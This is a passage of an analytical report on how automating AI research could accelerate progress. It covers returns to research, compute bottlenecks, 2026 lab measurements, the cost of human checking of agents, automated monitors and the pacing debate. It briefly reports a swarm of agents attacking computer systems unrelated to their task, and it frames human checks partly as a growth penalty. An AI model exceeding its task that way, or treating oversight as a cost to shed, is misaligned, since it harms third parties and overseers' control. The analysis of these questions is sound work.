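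That figure may be too low, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than its own. Chan and colleagues note that the figure may also be too high, because some new algorithms work well only in very large models, so part of the measured progress in software may have come from the growth in computing. The true r is probably near one, so a small error in the estimate can reverse the conclusion about whether progress accelerates or fades.

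### The time to a tenfold pace

The research equation shows how quickly progress would accelerate. Let the level of software, A, start at one and grow at an initial rate of g₀. After full automation, research effort rises in proportion to A. If doubling research effort doubles the pace, λ is one and β is 1/r, so

growth rate of software = g₀ × A^(1 − 1/r)

Call this growth rate g. As A grows at rate g, g itself grows at (1 − 1/r) × g. It follows that 1/g, which is proportional to the time software takes to double, falls by the same amount every year, namely 1 − 1/r. For a tenfold pace, 1/g has to fall from 1/g₀ to a tenth of that, a drop of 0.9/g₀. Therefore

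years to a tenfold pace = 0.9 / [(1 − 1/r) × g₀]

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, which makes g₀ about 1.85 a year. If r is 1.2, the doubling time shrinks by 1.4 months a year, and efficiency is growing ten times as fast as today after 35 months. If r is 1.9, the doubling time shrinks by 3.9 months a year, and growth reaches that rate after 12 months.

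Chan and colleagues get 17 months, at which point a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. They average the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of 1.39. For that r, the formula above gives 21 months with its assumed λ of one, and 15 months with a λ of 1.40. Their figure is two months longer than the latter because they assume the whole first doubling takes 4.5 months, although progress would already be speeding up during it.

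A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when most economists expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most one. So 21 months is the better central figure, and it would be longer if AI researchers duplicated each other's work.

### The lead over a human-run rival

Suppose a rival starts with the same software and chips but has people direct every project, and their time now limits its research. Its research effort then grows only as fast as its staff. If it hires fast enough, its software keeps doubling every 4.5 months. The table shows the automated company's lead in months of progress at that pace. It also shows the lead if the rival's research effort stays constant.

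| | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a tenfold pace | 35 months | 12 months |
| Lead after one year, rival keeps today's pace | 2 months | 17 months |
| Lead after two years, rival keeps today's pace | 13 months | 10 years |
| Lead after one year, rival's effort constant | 7 months | 20 months |
| Lead after two years, rival's effort constant | 26 months | 11 years |

With an r of 1.9, the modeled pace becomes infinite after 14 months, so the two-year figures in that column assume the pace is capped at ten times today's. To maintain today's pace, the rival must expand its research effort between 2.6-fold and 4.7-fold a year, depending on r. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, so a real rival would probably fall between the two cases.

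With a lead of 13 months, the automated company's software is almost eight times as efficient as its rival's. But it passed the rival's current level only six months earlier, because it has been moving faster. If the rule ended at that point and the rival automated its own research, it would follow the same path six months behind, and those six months would represent more and more progress. A company that restores human direction after a competitor has automated therefore falls behind, and dropping human direction later does not make up the lost time.

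These figures start from today's pace and leave out any jump in speed when a company replaces thousands of people with millions of AI researchers. Forethought guesses that such a jump might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month but r is only 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still doubles five times in ten months. A human-run rival would need two and a half years for the same five doublings. The automated company would therefore be 20 months ahead, even though its progress was already slowing.

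Over a year or two, then, r matters less than the size of the initial jump, which depends on whether a much larger workforce can speed up the research.

### Too few chips for the experiments

A larger workforce helps little if it has to wait for chips to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu use what companies buy to estimate how easily labour can replace computing, and get two conflicting results. Chips have become much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies have responded by using far more computing per employee, which points to an elasticity of 2.58. But models have also grown, so testing an idea on a model close in size to the best one has become more expensive. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would leave the automated company with no lead.

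Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. A different ratio would not affect the estimates if it were constant, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because the assumption holds the number of large experiments fixed.

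Ho and Whitfill also consider a case in between, with an elasticity of one. If computing contributes two thirds of research effort, AI labour contributes only the other third. This cuts each estimate of r to a third of its value, or between 0.4 and 0.6, so software progress would fade at a company with a fixed stock of chips.

However, AI companies keep buying chips. If both companies' computing continues to grow 3.7-fold a year, the automated company's AI workforce grows with both its chips and its software. With the figures for OpenAI again, an r of 0.96 and a λ of one, its software progress speeds up from threefold a year to about sixfold and then levels off. Its lead is about 3 months after one year and 9 months after two, not far from the figures for an explosive r of 1.2. A company would therefore have much the same reason to automate whether r was 0.96 or 1.2.

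Tom Davidson's related reply, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, is that the ceiling on the pace of progress may be high even if computing and labour are complements. In one of his examples, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, and unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. Such a ceiling rules out an endless explosion, but a company working even ten times as fast as its rival would, in one year, gain a lead equal to nine years of the rival's progress.

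For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while computing for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast with 900 times as much labour. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take, and one said that a backlog of experiments already existed.

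If labour and computing have equal weight, those guesses correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and 0.93. So the researchers thought of the two as complements, but even with the lowest guess, the automated company is a year ahead after one year. They expected AI to get more out of each experiment by catching subtle mistakes, stopping unpromising runs early and choosing better tests, though they disagreed about how much this would help. Some techniques work only in large models, which limits how far small experiments can replace large ones.

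The interviewers found the five researchers through their professional networks and spoke with them in March 2024. The interviewers consider the sample most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews are weak evidence, but they come from people who had run such experiments themselves.

Data could be a separate constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts at problems and learn from the ones that work. AI research offers similar feedback when an agent can test whether a change makes training faster. Such feedback is harder to get in biology, where someone may have to run a laboratory experiment.

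### Work that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to wait for earlier results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a change, make it, test it and repeat. Most growth models leave out this limit, so they imply that a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress at once.

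Trammell proposes a ceiling on the number of researchers a company can use productively at once. Better tools, such as simulators that allow parallel tests or software that coordinates large teams of agents, raise the ceiling. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation brings faster but steady growth.

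In the simple equation with a λ of one, the threshold is again 1/r. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software must raise the usable workforce by at least 0.83 of a doubling for progress to accelerate. With an r of 1.9, 0.53 of a doubling is enough. Nobody has measured how much each doubling of software actually raises the usable workforce in AI research.

AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with all the last one's knowledge, and copies can share code and experimental records without months of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when machines replace people. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies could train their models to approach problems in more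 varied ways, though he says today's models are much less varied than a human team.

Long training runs are the clearest case of work that has to be done in order. Chan and colleagues estimate that some take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks, or nearly seven times during a three-month run. The company could use those improvements in its next model, but the model already in training would miss many of them, and the AI researchers would be working with old software in the meantime.

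Forethought replies that better algorithms also make training more efficient. A company that doubled its training efficiency could finish a three-month run in six weeks, but it would have to give up some of the capability it could have gained by using the saved computing to train a better model. Companies can also keep improving a finished model through further training and better tools, without starting again. Chan and colleagues consider both options plausible but do not know how much either could help.

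Long runs would also slow a human-run rival, but they take up a larger share of the time in a company where everything else has become fast. They are therefore likely to reduce that company's lead, just as slow battery tests reduced the benefit of removing the chemist.

### How strong the loop is today

All these calculations begin with full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic's own figure for work completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether the help that AI already gives is enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They first published the paper in July and revised it in September. Leaving aside slower effects through the wider economy, which Davidson and colleagues include, the condition is

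returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

They put the first term at about one, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, which gives a third term of 6.5. The condition is then met if one extra point raises research effort by 15%. At that rate, doubling software doubles research effort, as Chan and colleagues assume for full automation.

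The second term is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software raises research effort by just under half. For the condition to hold over the whole period, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

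They also think that fourfold is an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But these are averages since early 2025, and the effect of each new point seems to be growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

The threshold is also uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research effort still triples, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculate. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage at the largest scale, raises the threshold to 18%. Their conclusion that the loop falls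 short is reasonable, but using the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that part needs, training becomes only twice as efficient, which is worth 4.5 months of progress. There is some evidence of this pattern from an experiment in which METR asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors continued to find improvements for about $2,500 per 1%.

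A lead in AI research might not become a lead in the market either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with research on algorithms, from the broad abilities that customers pay for. AI might improve quickly at optimising training code, because a computer can check the results within minutes, but slowly at giving legal advice or running a factory. The human-run rival could then be two years behind in training efficiency and still have a competitive product, at least until the other company used its cheaper training to build a better model.

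None of this rules out a large acceleration. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that they found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks. In a 2025 forecasting study, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. A company moving three times as fast as its rival would gain two years of progress on it every year.

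### What to measure first

Watching for faster progress would not be enough to judge how strong the feedback loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that improvements can start to compound from one model to the next before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without compounding, for example when a company is buying many more chips.

Cunningham and Whitfill consider the link from AI capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. To estimate a company's lead, it would help most to know how much faster software improves when a research team gets many more AI researchers but no more computing for experiments. The table shows how much the answer could change the estimate. It weights labour and computing equally and assumes that the automated company gets 100 times as much labour as its rival, with no further feedback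 during the year.

| Elasticity between labour and computing | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0, close to Whitfill and Wu's estimate with large experiments | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1 year |
| 0.83, Davidson's example | 6 times | 5 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 9 years |
| 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's baseline | 35 times | 34 years |

By comparison, raising r from 1.2 to 1.9 increases the one-year lead from 2 months to 17 months. The longest leads in the table are unrealistic because limits on parallel work would almost certainly take effect first, but the first three rows are consistent with what is known.

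A developer could test how much additional agents help by giving similar teams one, ten or a hundred times as many agents, with the same computing power for experiments and the same deadline. Trammell proposes running a test like this on NanoGPT, then repeating it with better coordination tools to see whether more agents become useful. Tests on small models would not be enough, because the disagreement is partly about whether results at that scale carry over to the largest models. Ho and Whitfill note that only a few organisations could afford to check whether they do.

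Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies start more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. They also suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for these AI systems, the part of the budget that would grow most if AI were replacing people.

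## What AI developers measured in their own research in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. By autumn, agents were doing a large and fast-growing share of it, almost all under human direction. At current success rates, a company that stopped checking its agents' work would gain perhaps a month of progress a year. That gain would rise steeply once agents could finish 90% of their tasks without help.

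### What OpenAI counted

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. An agent workday is eight hours of one agent running. Before June, people had worked more hours than agents. The ratio shows how heavily researchers use agents, but it is a poor measure of how much faster the research goes, because an agent can write a day's worth of code in an hour or spend that hour pursuing a mistake.

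Success rates bear more directly on the growth cost of keeping humans in charge. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave agents by how long each would have taken a person, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents completed them. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the results of OpenAI's November follow-up, which extended the figures to October. From March to October, the share of tasks agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

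Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Suppose a project needs one task of each kind, each would take a person three hours, and people redo whatever the agents get wrong. Ignoring the time to check the results, the project would take 2.9 human hours on average instead of six. More than three quarters of that time would go on the serving code, so making agents better at monitoring would save at most about 0.6 hours.

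Research projects also consist of many tasks, so an agent that finishes nearly half its tasks alone is still a long way from running a project alone. If each of ten tasks had an independent 46% chance of success, agents would complete all ten unaided in about one project in 2,400. At 90%, they would do so in about one in three. The true rates should be higher, because real agents can notice and repair some of their earlier mistakes.

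OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. A finished task may therefore have to wait for someone to decide what to do with it. Very little of the text OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the first months of 2026 needed at least one human intervention.

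### What Anthropic counted

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, counts only lines in production that the company can attribute to Claude. Ordinary programs automatically generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20% of the code.

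The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In the March poll mentioned earlier, its research staff estimated about a fourfold gain in their own output. METR later estimated only a twofold gain in the company's overall progress. The gains are largest in lines of code and smaller in measures closer to model improvement, partly because extra code is often less valuable than the code people would have written anyway. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey likewise reported a larger gain in speed, about threefold, than in the value of their work.

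Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures the share of research that AI leads, using a scale based on one from Epoch AI. At the level called "AI leads", a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of that work had reached at least the level at which AI and people collaborate. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

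People still direct the research that AI leads in this sense, and would even if the share reached 100%. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is therefore good evidence of how much work people can hand over without giving up control, but it does not by itself show that their control is slowing anything down.

### How much faster AI progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best estimate of overall progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

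The public evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

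Outsiders cannot check that last figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the new acceleration, but it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

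Anthropic's account was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the pace, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

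METR's estimate compares research that uses AI heavily with human-directed research that used it less, and people directed the AI-heavy research too. Globaia, summarising the assessment, notes that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The doubling is therefore a gain that human-directed research has already achieved, so it does not measure the acceleration penalty.

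If Anthropic's research pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so a ban on AI in its research would slow it by 40%. With METR's low and high figures for the pace, and the same 80%, the slowdown would be 18% or 53%. A rule requiring human direction would be much less strict than a ban, and a company could accept it and keep nearly all of the gain from AI.

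In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much extra research labour a doubling of the pace of progress implies. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing for training. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers and computing for experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of one, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allows for a two-to-threefold speed-up in algorithms, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster research also reaches the harder ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

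If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental computing is 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. So if AI really has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, experimental computing must be a weaker bottleneck than that elasticity implies.

Observers already disagreed before METR's visit about whether all this amounts to the start of a feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the two positions. Some observers think AI's help with AI research looks like the early stage of an intelligence explosion. Others see tools in a workflow that people still direct, comparable to programming languages replacing machine code or spreadsheets replacing paper.

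The 2026 figures fit the second description of how people work, and a doubled pace is more than its comparisons would suggest. But a large one-off boost could also double the pace for a few years. A pace that kept rising while staff and computing grew no faster than before would be a stronger sign of a loop. METR has not yet found this, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

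### Human checking as the limiting step

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, models how human direction of AI agents changes as the agents improve. In the model, the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially, but the cost of checking the result does not, because checking depends on human time and attention. The amount of work people can afford to automate therefore grows much faster than the amount they can afford to check.

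Suppose an agent charges $100 for a task today and the price halves every six months. Checking the task takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, so the checked task costs $150. Two years later it costs about $56, of which $50 is for the check. Making the agent free would then save only $6. Checking time also limits how many tasks a company can approve, just as the battery chemist's forty-hour week limited her to ten cycles.

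A company whose agents can produce more than its people can check may leave the extra work undone, check less carefully, or have AI do the checking. If it leaves the work undone, it takes the full acceleration penalty. Checking less carefully or using AI to check reduces the penalty by loosening human direction. The paper argues that firms will profit from using unchecked work because other people bear part of the harm if the work goes wrong.

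Anthropic has run into this limit in code review. If an engineer spent a tenth of the week reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much with equal care would now take four fifths of the week. The company responded with an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Those bugs had got past the existing process, so AI review is a useful addition to human review. The result doesn't show that AI could replace human reviewers, because nobody reported how many of the bugs people catch the AI would miss.

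People have already stopped checking AI agents' individual actions. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August and analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Reading a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 16,500 people working full-time for the month. Instead, an automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, few enough for eleven people to spend five minutes on each. Yang notes that the blocking rate is not an error rate, since the monitor may block harmless actions and allow harmful ones.

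People directing AI-assisted research already choose projects, set limits and judge results, and no longer watch the work itself. This keeps the growth penalty low, but it makes the value of human direction depend on the monitor and on whether people can recognise a bad result.

### How the penalty grows as agents improve

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of how much checking slows research. The calculation assumes that each task would take a person three hours, and that someone spends 20 minutes checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. It also assumes that failures would still come to light without the check, for instance because the program crashes. The last column further assumes that all research labour consists of such tasks, and that labour and computing count equally.

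| Tasks agents finish unaided | Tasks per eight-hour human day, with checks | Without checks | Lead after one year from dropping checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (OpenAI, March) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1 month |
| 46% (OpenAI, October) | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1 month |
| 75% | 7.4 | 10.7 | 2 months |
| 90% | 12.6 | 26.7 | 5 months |
| 99% | 22 | 267 | 30 months |

At October's success rate, people spend most of their time repairing failures, so dropping the checks saves little time. As agents improve, repairs disappear and checking becomes nearly all the work people have left. The human-directed company keeps getting faster, but its speed levels off at 24 tasks a day, while a company without checks has no such limit.

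The figures for dropping checks also overstate the benefit when success rates are low. Without checks, more than half of the October tasks would go wrong, and some of the mistakes would carry over unnoticed into later experiments, because many research errors don't cause a crash. No sensible company would drop the checks today, even if the law allowed it. Companies would be much more tempted at a 99% success rate, though with 30,000 agents even a 1% failure rate would produce a great many errors.

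In OpenAI's data, agents went from 0.30 successes per failure in March to 0.85 in October on tasks of two to four hours. If that ratio kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would reach nine, a 90% success rate, early in 2028. The trend on tasks of four to eight hours gives the same date, which is about when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Agents would not pass 99% until 2029. Mowshowitz quotes a faster extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who reads Anthropic's figures as pointing to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Both extrapolations are weak because each rests on only two observations. Researchers also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

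Anthropic also has some evidence on whether people still choose what to work on better than AI does. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session down an unproductive path, and asked models what to do instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

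Together, these results favour leaving the choice with people for now. At those two rates, the model would win most comparisons only if more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions had been poor. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much better one step is than another, and the poor decisions may be the ones that waste weeks.

Choosing the question can also take very little time. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Requiring humans to do those two things would have barely slowed the research. However, the method did not transfer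 cleanly to full-scale models, so somebody still had to test whether a high score meant a useful discovery.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests another reason why a partial restriction might slow research less than it seems to. The company had evidence that its new model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and confined research on it to more secure systems. Within a week, it was allocating 59% fewer chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Researchers used the freed chips for other work, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that slows only some projects can leave most of the chips in use, although a week of data on chip use doesn't show whether the substitute research was as valuable.

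Records of how researchers spend their time would show the penalty more directly than success rates or shares of code. If checking and approving take a share s of all research hours, dropping them multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − s). In the table above, s is 17% at October's success rate and 53% when agents succeed at 90% of tasks. Proposals for tracking automation inside AI companies include this kind of time record. OpenAI's November report has a section on how its researchers allocate their time, but to measure the penalty, the company would need to separate checks that researchers choose to make from those a rule requires.

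The same proposals include tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. A rising share would suggest that AI is replacing human labour, though it could also mean only that experiments have become more expensive. Under the proposals, companies would also record incidents in which an AI system subverts human control. Without such a record, a company can calculate how many months its checks add to research but cannot tell what they prevent, and a rival deciding whether to drop its own checks would know only about the delay.

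## The 2026 pacing debate: would the gap force developers and states to compete?

At present, a developer that keeps people in charge of its research might fall about a month behind a rival that drops its checks each year. Whether that would force the developer to drop its own checks depends less on the growth at stake than on how dangerous it thinks autonomous research is. During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said that competition was keeping them from slowing down alone, and several asked governments to slow all the companies together.

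### From the employees' letter to Congress

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, but they did not estimate the cost of slowing down. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

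Anthropic's chief executive followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

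Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view delay would harm people. But he expects an extra year or two of safety work to greatly reduce the risk. He argues that if companies coordinated, they would keep both their commercial position and the US lead. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

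Others asked who would benefit from a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. One answer is that competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei had conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Within a week, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

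The administration preferred cooperation to regulation, and the vice president defended that position when the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. The administration has since become stricter about checks but has not limited how fast developers may go. Its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

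One problem was that nobody had settled what pacing meant. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argued that without a definite mechanism, opponents would attack things supporters didn't want, and supporters would promise benefits that wouldn't appear. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked Congress for a *waiting period* of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days voluntarily, and had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

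On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) also report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Sacks replied that Amodei's plan was regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot.

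That objection is reasonable for audits and risk assessments, which may cost nearly as much for a small model as for a large one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to much stronger frontier models. Anthropic's own version covers only models that advance the frontier. A law written that way would hold back whichever company was ahead while the others could catch up, so it is hard to see how the leader would benefit.

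Congress had three serious bills before it by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, deals with the speed of research. It would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, the agency could ban fully automated AI research.

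Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, most of its provisions would not take effect until mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

There is less to report about China. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline doesn't commit either country to a slower pace.

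### How long the proposed delays are

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how these measures would change the timetable. The figures below are medians from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
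| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The estimates assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay accumulates because researchers get each new model late and so build the next one with weaker help.

In the same model, the six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The estimate and Amodei can both be right, because customers notice when a product is six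 weeks late even if the research has hardly slowed.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

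A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term e, called *enmity*, measures how much worse losing to a rival is than winning. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

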